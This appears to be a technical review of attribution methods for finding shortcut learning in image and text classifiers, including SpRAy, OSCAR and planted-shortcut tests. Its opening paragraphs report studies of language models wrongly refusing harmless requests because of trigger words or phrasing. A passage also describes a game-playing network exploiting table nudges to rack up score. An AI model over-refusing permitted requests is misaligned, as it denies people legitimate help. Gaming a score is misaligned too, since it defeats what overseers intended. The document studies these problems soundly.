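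*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly each word in a vocabulary triggers refusal. It compares the model's internal activations for harm-related words with those for matched neutral words, and uses the difference to rank the rest of the vocabulary. Adding a single word to a request could affect whether the model refused. This is more direct evidence than a high attribution score, because the rest of the request stayed the same.

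Ordinary phrasing may trigger refusals too, not just dangerous-sounding words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and examines the ordinary phrasing that remains. In the model's internal representations, harmless requests that it refused were closer to this remaining text than harmless requests that it answered were. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model had learned to associate ordinary phrasing with refusal.

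The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often models wrongly refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on refusals with a stock opening wrongly refused more often than models trained only on the reasons for refusing. A neutral opening that didn't mention safety had a similar effect. Repetitive answers apparently make it easier for a model to link a keyword directly to a refusal.

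Liu and colleagues used their masking scores to find the words in harmful requests that most affected a refusal. A high score doesn't prove that a word is a shortcut, because in a harmful request the word may be real evidence of what the person wants. They therefore had another model write harmless requests containing the same words, and added these to the training data with helpful answers. This and a second change, which made the model less dependent on the formatting around a request, reduced wrongful refusals by more than 58 per cent. It is unclear from that figure how much of the reduction came from the added requests alone.

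## From single attribution maps to audits of a whole dataset

Several methods can compute attribution scores for the words of a prompt or the pixels of an X-ray. The main ones differ most in what they treat as the absence of a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a heatmap has meaning only relative to such assumptions and that researchers should report them alongside it.

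### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution scores multiply a feature's value by the gradient of the model's output with respect to it, as input reduction does for words. This method treats a value of zero as the feature's absence, but it estimates the effect of removing the feature from tiny changes around its actual value, so it fails where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* scores zero, even though it is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1.

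The cow classifier that uses both the object and the grass has the same problem. When both are present, its confidence is 0.9997 and barely responds to small changes in either feature, so each feature's attribution score is only 0.002.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, represents absence by a baseline input *x*′, usually a black image or, for text, an embedding of zeros. With the gradients added up along the straight line from there to the real input *x*, the score of feature *i* for a model *F* is

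IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα,

where α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. The scores add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

With an empty picture as the baseline, the cow classifier's confidence rises from 0.02 to 0.9997, and the object and the grass each score 0.49. If the baseline is an average picture, with both features at 0.5, the confidence starts at 0.88 and each feature scores only 0.06. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the scores divide up the whole output rather than the difference from another prediction.

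### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. Each neuron has a relevance, which it divides among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, give the rule as

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ *z*ᵢ′ⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

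where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. Because each step preserves the total, the pixel scores add up to the output. Under this basic rule, a pixel or neuron with the value zero contributes nothing and receives nothing, so zero plays the part of absence.

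Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP scores depend on a network's internal structure, so two networks that produce the same output for every input can get different scores. This is a drawback when searching for shortcuts, because no change to the input could reveal a difference between those two networks.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a method that stops at the last convolutional layer, which consists of many channels, each a small grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds up the weighted grids, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The method treats an inactive channel, rather than a missing pixel, as absence. For a ResNet50 and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the map is a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, so a small hospital tag shows up as a blotch at least 32 pixels wide.

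### Masking-based scores and the grass that the classifier ignores

LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs. It treats the stand-in as absence, so it is exposed to missingness bias. SHAP also compares inputs with different features present, but it divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Starting with every feature absent, it adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The cow adds 0.86 to the first classifier's confidence if added before the grass and 0.12 if added after, so its score is the average, 0.49.

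SHAP can represent a missing feature in several ways. It can fill in a fixed reference value, take values from other examples in the data, or average only over examples that match the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that the last two methods agree only when the features are independent, which a spurious correlation rules out.

The other cow classifier ignores grass. Suppose it is tested on a collection in which half the pictures show a cow on grass and half show neither. If SHAP fills in absent features with values from random pictures, the cow scores 0.49 and the grass zero. If SHAP averages only over matching examples, grass alone implies a cow, because every picture with grass has one, so the credit is split and each scores 0.25. An auditor would then suspect a shortcut that the model doesn't have. Using values from random pictures avoids this mistake, but it makes the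 model process cows without grass and grass without cows, which it never saw in training.

The methods can also disagree about a cue that works only in combination with another. Suppose a classifier's output is the smaller of two numbers, the visibility of a hospital tag and the visibility of a cloudy patch. Sundararajan and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, with values equivalent to 1 for the tag and 3 for the patch and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the tag and none to the patch, even though removing the patch would reduce the output to zero. The Shapley value assigns half the credit to each.

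### Where, but not what, and only in one image

Even a map from a well-chosen method shows only where the evidence lies. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs that all had a watermark in the corner, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. The heatmaps highlight the watermark but don't show that its boldness is what matters. When two cues overlap, such as the structure of a tissue sample and its colour cast, location doesn't distinguish them.

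Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that played Atari pinball better than people do. As training went on, its LRP maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers learned why only by watching the games, in which the network nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled over a switch repeatedly.

A strange map may also be the fault of the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a problem with the model from a problem with the method. Sarpong and Commey report that a comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also report a theorem showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements all at once.

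A single attribution map covers only one image, which may not contain the cue. In the best-known case, about one in five horse photographs had a copyright tag. Someone who looked at the maps for five randomly chosen horse photographs would have about a one in three chance of seeing no tag.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to examine the maps for a whole dataset. It has the following steps:

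1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, for example all the horse photographs.
2. Shrink the maps to a small, uniform size.
3. Link similar maps in a graph and divide it into clusters. In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the similarity of two maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ is exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly it falls with distance.
4. Estimate how many clusters there are from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. If the maps form four well-separated groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.
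5. Have a person look at the clusters and decide what each one represents.

They applied this to the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises a picture by statistics of its small patches. The horse photographs fell into four clusters. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it responded to the copyright tag.

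The tag takes up two clusters because the method groups maps by the location of their bright areas, not by meaning. A cue that appears in different places can therefore be split over several clusters, and two different cues in the same corner can end up in one cluster.

Editing the photographs gave stronger evidence for the shortcut. Removing the tag from horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction but barely affected that of a neural network with about the same accuracy. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

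The neural network also had a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane maps that highlighted these borders, and using a different kind of padding strongly affected the output. The team had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. The padding shows the value of SpRAy better than the tag does, because the researchers had found the tag from individual heatmaps.

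### OSCAR and cues that people cannot see

SpRAy relies on a person to recognise the cue in a cluster. That won't work for a patient's sex in a brain scan, which a network can predict but clinicians generally can't see. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace the person's judgment with a comparison between models. Their method, OSCAR, uses three:

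- the model under audit, whose training data may link the label to an attribute such as sex
- an attribute model, which predicts that attribute from the same kind of image
- a reference model, which does the same task as the audited model but learns from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels.

OSCAR computes an attribution map for each model and test image and divides the image into regions, using a grid or an anatomical atlas. It averages the scores within each region, ranks the regions from most to least important, and takes each region's median rank over all the images. Ranking removes differences in scale between the maps, and averaging smooths out noise in single pixels.

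If the audited model relies on signs of sex, it should rank the regions much as the attribute model does. But any two models might favour the middle of the picture, so OSCAR also removes what the reference model can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, does the same for the attribute model, and correlates what is left over. With *A* for the audited model, *B* for the attribute model and *C* for the reference, this partial correlation is

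ρ = (*r*_AB − *r*_AC *r*_BC) / √[(1 − *r*_AC²)(1 − *r*_BC²)],

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. Suppose the reference model's ranks correlate at 0.8 with those of both other models. A correlation of 0.64 between the audited model and the attribute model then gives a partial correlation of zero, because their resemblance to the reference explains all of it. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.72. OSCAR also calculates the plain correlation *r*_AB and a version that removes the reference from the audited model only, but the partial correlation responded best to changes in the strength of the shortcut.

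Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in face photographs, with gender as the attribute, and on fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the attribute. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. High correlations are unsurprising for the faces and X-rays, because 99.5 per cent of the training images followed the planted association, so the audited model had almost the same labels to learn as the attribute model.

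A better test weakened the association in steps, until the exceptions made up 40 per cent of the training images. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose and the partial correlation fell, as expected if the correlation measures reliance on the attribute. It moved towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces. Achara and colleagues think the change of sign indicates a cue in a fixed place, such as the lower part of the face, while signs of sex in an X-ray are more spread out. That is plausible, but two datasets aren't enough to establish it.

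A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal activations of the audited face model and the reference model almost equally well, scoring 0.98 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the reference model did far better on the worst-served group. The classifier's scores therefore did not show which model relied on gender. OSCAR is better suited to this because it compares the evidence the models use for their predictions.

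Its significance test is probably too generous. The test shuffles the regions 10,000 times to see how often chance gives such a high correlation, and this treats the regions as independent. But a Grad-CAM map from the ResNet50 has only 49 cells, and the researchers divided the pictures into at least 64 regions, so neighbouring regions share much of their information.

OSCAR locates the cue by mapping how much each region adds to the partial correlation. Achara and colleagues used these maps to weaken the signal from suspicious regions inside the network and strengthen the signal from the others. On the faces, this raised ResNet50's accuracy for the worst-served group from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1 per cent. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent for ResNet50 and fell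 slightly for InceptionV3. The cue's location was evidently much more useful for the faces than for the X-rays, where both the fluid and the signs of sex vary in position or spread over the picture.

OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, so that a given region corresponds to the same thing in each. Someone must also name the attribute in advance. OSCAR would not have found the copyright tag unless a researcher had already suspected tags and labelled them.

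### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A median over the whole dataset can hide a cue that appears only in some images or changes position. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) therefore calculates the partial correlations separately for each image. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the reference explains, and the task map shows where the audited model agrees with the reference beyond what the attribute model explains.

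They joined the two maps for each image into one list of numbers and looked for recurring patterns with two methods. K-means assigns each image to the group whose average it most resembles. Non-negative matrix factorisation describes each image as a mixture of a few patterns, so an image can belong partly to several groups. The main experiments used matrix factorisation with eight groups.

The groups differed in their error rates. Of the ten most typical images in one group of face photographs, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. The researchers also estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used these estimates to pick the riskiest fifth of the other half. Across the datasets and models, that fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. An auditor with gender labels could check the errors for blond men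 directly, but the groups also show which parts of those images the model relied on.

To test whether the regions highlighted by the maps affected the predictions, the researchers masked an eighth of each picture, choosing either the regions highest on the shortcut map, those highest on the task map, or random ones. They then measured the gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy. The table shows the change in this gap, in percentage points, for maps averaged over each shortcut group. A positive change means the gap grew.

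| Dataset and attribute | Model | Gap before | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, gender | ResNet | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| | ViT | 23.7 | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| Fluid around the lungs, sex | ResNet | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| | ViT | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Land or water bird, background | ResNet | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
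| | ViT | 41.6 | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Tumour tissue, medical centre | ResNet | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| | ViT | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| Melanoma, image source | ResNet | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| | ViT | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Masking the task regions usually hurt performance most, so those maps seem to find evidence that the models need. Masking the shortcut regions narrowed the gap in only three of the ten cases. In one of these, random masking narrowed it by almost as much, and in another, masking the task regions narrowed it slightly more. In the third, the ViT on chest X-rays, the gap grew by 3.2 points when the researchers used each image's own map instead of the group's.

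The shortcut maps may still be right despite these results, because a black square over an eighth of the picture can't remove a forest background or a colour cast, and the squares themselves may affect the prediction. Achara and colleagues regard the masking tests as inconclusive for similar reasons. They had more success adjusting features inside the network. They multiplied the features at each location by a factor between 0 and 2, low in shortcut regions and high in task regions. With the group maps, this narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 points, and slightly raised accuracy. Repeating the adjustment over five rounds narrowed the ViT's gap on chest X-rays by 20.3 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4.

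A region counts as evidence of a shortcut when both models rank it higher than the reference predicts, or when both rank it lower. A bright area on the shortcut map may therefore be one that neither model uses much.

### A test with eight examples of the exception

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy works when exceptions to a spurious correlation are very rare. They used five image tasks, four of them in two versions. The cues were background brightness, the boldness of the watermark on faces, gender in photographs of blond and dark-haired people, the colour cast of tissue slides from two hospitals, and ovarian follicle size. Except for the follicles, each version had 1,000 images, and in at least one class 98 per cent of the images followed the correlation. Each group of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images.

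Delzer and Bender then tried to correct a ResNet-18 trained on these data. Four of the five correction methods require labels for which images contain the cue, so they ran these four once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged first over the groups formed by class and cue and then over the datasets.

| Method | What it does | All nine versions, true labels | Five versions, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
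|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the internal activations | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
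| CFKD | Adds generated images that a teacher has labelled | 84.1 | 85.0 | Needs no cue labels |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions and second on two. On one version of the tissue slides it brought no improvement, and Delzer and Bender could not explain why. They conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better than the others. The ranking deserves some caution because both researchers have also published work on CFKD. In addition, CFKD's teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, while DFR had to retrain on images that the network had already mostly memorised.

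The ranking is also weak evidence about attribution maps, because CFKD doesn't use them, and neither do P-ClArC and RR-ClArC when given true labels. The quality of SpRAy's labels tests attribution directly, and the labels were too poor to use for four of the nine versions: both versions of the hair-colour task, where the cue was gender, and one version each of the watermark and tissue tasks. Even on the other watermark version, SpRAy put 30 images into a group of exceptions that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Its labels were consistently accurate only when the cue was plain background brightness.

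Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results. Clear heatmaps did not help much. Sensible-looking maps of the faces often gave useless clusters, and poor-looking maps of the squares gave good ones.

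In some of these failures, SpRAy may still have found real shortcuts. On the tissue slides, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and on the hair-colour photographs it often grouped them by background colour. Neither was the cue that Delzer and Bender had planned, so the labels were wrong for their purpose. But the network may well have used these cues, and SpRAy is meant to find unplanned ones. Nobody removed the bar or changed the background to check whether the network relied on them.

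### Choosing a model with two validation images

Choosing among corrected models was the other problem, and better labels would not have solved it. When a group has only two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. Suppose a search tries 100 settings, and every resulting model classifies about half of the exceptions correctly. The versions with two groups of exceptions have four exceptions in the validation set, and a model would get all four right by luck one time in 16. About six of the 100 models would then appear to have overcome the shortcut.

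The results show this kind of noise. On one version of the background-brightness task, where SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, RR-ClArC reached 79.6 per cent with the true labels and 86.8 per cent with SpRAy's. With P-ClArC on one version of the hair-colour task, a correction near the start of the network did best on the validation images, but one in the middle did best on the much larger test set.

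On the watermarked faces, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels reached only 57.0 per cent, although one of the 20 models with the best validation scores would have done about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels. The noisy labels still allowed a good correction but made it impossible to identify. This problem affected RR-ClArC and P-ClArC most because they have many settings to tune, and a longer search makes it more likely that a model will score well in validation by chance.

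More validation images of the exceptions would help with any of these methods. If a model is right half the time on a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy there is about 35 percentage points with two images and 7 with 50. Collecting those images requires knowing what the exceptions look like, which is what an audit with SpRAy is supposed to show.

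## Testing detection methods on models with planted shortcuts

Nobody has a complete list of the cues a real model relies on, so nobody can say what an audit missed. Researchers address this by planting a shortcut, confirming that the model has learned it, and checking whether a detection method reveals it. Such an experiment may test whether a method can confirm a cue the user already suspects, or whether it can lead an unsuspecting user to the cue. Discovering a cue is much harder than confirming one, so good results on confirmation are weak evidence that a method can discover cues.

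### Wolves, huskies and snow

The idea that explanations expose shortcuts owes much to an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

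The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They looked at ten predictions from a classifier, which was wrong only on a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, looked at LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, and answered the questions again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
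|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, so the experiment tested whether they could discover it themselves. The test was easy because snow filled much of the picture and both mistakes pointed to it. Twelve students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. No group answered twice without explanations, so part of the increase may come from a second look at the pictures. Explanations of a reliable classifier might also have lowered trust, but no students saw any. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

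Another of their experiments did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The one trained on the raw posts reached 94.0 per cent accuracy on the usual test set but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the same subjects, because the posts contained telltale headers and author names. The other, trained after the researchers removed many such features, reached 88.6 per cent on the test set and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Online workers who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side were good at choosing the one that would do better in the real world, but an auditor with only one model can't make that comparison.

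Later studies added the missing control group. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reuses the husky task and gives some participants an uninformative explanation. *VisionLogic* (2025) follows the same design, in which people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new pictures. In one comparison, people who saw VisionLogic's explanations did better than those who saw other methods' explanations, but not quite as well as those who saw none.

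### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested more strictly whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis by a hospital tag, and ask whether she could discover this from the explanations without already knowing about the tag.

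They planted three cues, each paired with a single class: a tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, for example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty images. They also used knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

To check that a model had learned the cue, they calculated a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model now assigned to that class. For example, if a model assigns 200 untagged hand images to classes other than "pre-puberty", and 180 of them become "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, its score is 0.9. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

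A high score means that the cue can override the other evidence, but the model still needs the bones to tell the other four stages apart. The cut-offs exclude models that rely moderately on a cue, and these may be harder to detect.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares a spurious model's map for an image with the cue to an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the method can confirm a suspected cue.
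- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares a spurious model's map with a normal model's map for the same clean image. A high value means that a user who has only clean images is unlikely to notice anything wrong.
- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps for the same image with the cue. A high value means that a normal model can look as if it relied on the cue. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

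All of these use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and values above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for bone age. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

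| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

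Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps can confirm that a model uses a visible cue the user knows about, but not that it uses a blur. They also conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue, and that they can suggest a model uses a cue when it doesn't.

### What the similarity scores can bear

The first conclusion looks too generous. If a map is to confirm that a model relies on a tag, it should match the ideal map better than a normal model's map does. For bone age, the gap between K-SSD and FAM-GT is 0.21 for integrated gradients but only 0.09 for the plain gradient. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the spurious models and 0.76 for the normal ones, so the normal models' maps matched the ideal map slightly better. A bright tag on a single map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it, even for someone who already suspected the tag.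 The spurious score is much better evidence, and calculating it requires no map.

Guided backpropagation has the highest K-SSD, but its maps for spurious and normal models are the most alike. Earlier research that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that maps of this kind barely depend on the network's higher layers. The method may highlight the tag only because it has sharp edges.

The CCM values are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the maps of normal and spurious models on untagged hands had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by Adebayo and colleagues' scale. The maps therefore did differ, and by their definition a high value would be discouraging. Yet they cite these results as evidence that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag.

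They are probably right, but for a reason that the number doesn't measure. The engineer has only one model and one map, so if the map highlights the wrist more than the fingers, she can't tell that this is unusual unless she knows what a normal model's map would highlight. Getting a normal model would require training one on data without the cue, which is difficult before anybody knows what the cue is.

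The difference may not come from the shortcut either. Two normal networks can produce different maps just because they started from different random weights. Comparing pairs of normal models would show how much of the difference comes from the starting weights, but none of the measures includes such a comparison. If two normal models also matched at about 0.37, the low CCM would contain no information about the tag.

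CCM also assumes that the engineer sees only clean images, which is realistic if she tests the model on films from her own hospital. But if she uses held-out images from the original collection, the pre-puberty films will have the tag too, and she might notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. With TCAV, the user collects example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and the method measures how sensitive the model's predictions of a class are to that concept. When the researchers tested for the planted cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between normal and spurious models. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a test image with the cue, more of the top-ranked training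 images had the cue too. However, the user has to choose such a test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

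| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed TCAV group rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know about the cue, which is true if "works" means that people refuse to deploy the model. But uninformed people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the spurious model a 3 and the normal model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. SmoothGrad and TCAV apparently made people somewhat suspicious of the spurious model, while the influential training images made them more cautious about both models.

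The results still differ greatly from those of the husky study, where only three of 27 students trusted the bad classifier after seeing the explanations. But those students had all studied machine learning, and they had seen two mistakes that revealed the classifier's reliance on snow.

### A classifier in place of the user

Within the year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three measures are very hard to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps for a task with hearts and ovals in which a stripe was the planted cue. The ideal heatmaps highlighted exactly what they should, and the random ones were pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on K-SSD and 0.991 on CCM, while the random maps scored 0.965 and 0.996, so a reader could hardly tell from the scores alone which maps were useful.

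This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. The scale of the values may explain the difference, because SSIM contains small constants that prevent division by zero. With the usual constants for images whose values run from 0 to 1, two unrelated noise maps with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.3 score about 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the constants dominate and the maps score about 0.998. A rule of thumb for SSIM therefore carries over between studies only if they scale their maps the same way.

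Cardozo and colleagues replace the similarity scores with a test of whether a second classifier can identify a spurious model from its explanations:

1. Train 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it, each from a different random start.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test this classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

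The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance. The random heatmaps scored 0.512 and the ideal ones 0.823. They had first considered using the classifier's average loss. For an ideal classifier, that loss in bits equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. The divergence is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers were usually not accurate enough for this relationship to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

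They then applied the test to integrated gradients on two collections of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image.

| Cue | dSprites, cue's class, cue present | dSprites, cue's class, clean | dSprites, other classes, clean | 3dshapes, other classes, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.902 | 0.837 | 0.590 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.958 | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.997 |
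| Noise | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.984 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify a spurious model from a heatmap of a clean image in an unrelated class, although people saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in those heatmaps. The low CCM values of Adebayo and colleagues may therefore have reflected a real difference. The experiment also accounts properly for random starts, because the classifier had to recognise models it had never seen.

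This doesn't show that an auditor could discover an unknown cue in the same way. Cardozo and colleagues call the cue unknown because nobody points it out in the explanation, but the classifier could learn its traces from 70 models with exactly that cue, all labelled as spurious. A stricter test would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes and test it on models that rely on noise. Until a classifier passes such a test, we know only that heatmaps contain information about the shortcut, and reading it may require knowing what to look for.

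### Planted words

With text, it is easier to say whether a map points to the right place, because the cue is a definite word or pair of words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, proposed the following protocol:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut words and change the label to match. Add these to the training data, and make a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
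3. Train one model on the mixed data and one on the original data.
4. Check that the first model has learned the shortcut.
5. Rank the words of each test example by their attribution scores.
6. Count how many of the shortcut words are at the top.

The fourth step is to check that the model trained on mixed data gets almost everything right on the shortcut test set, and that the model trained on the original data does no better than chance there. In the experiments, the first model scored at least 99.7 per cent and the second scored 50 per cent, so only the shortcut could have predicted the labels.

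The three kinds of planted shortcut use made-up words such as "#0" and "#1". In the simplest, one word determines the label. In the second, that word determines the label only if another special word is present. In the third, both words are always present and their order determines the label. The last two resemble a real shortcut in film reviews, where models learn to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means nothing on its own.

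The table shows the share of shortcut words among the top-ranked words for short film reviews (the SST2 dataset). It compares BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Attribution method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
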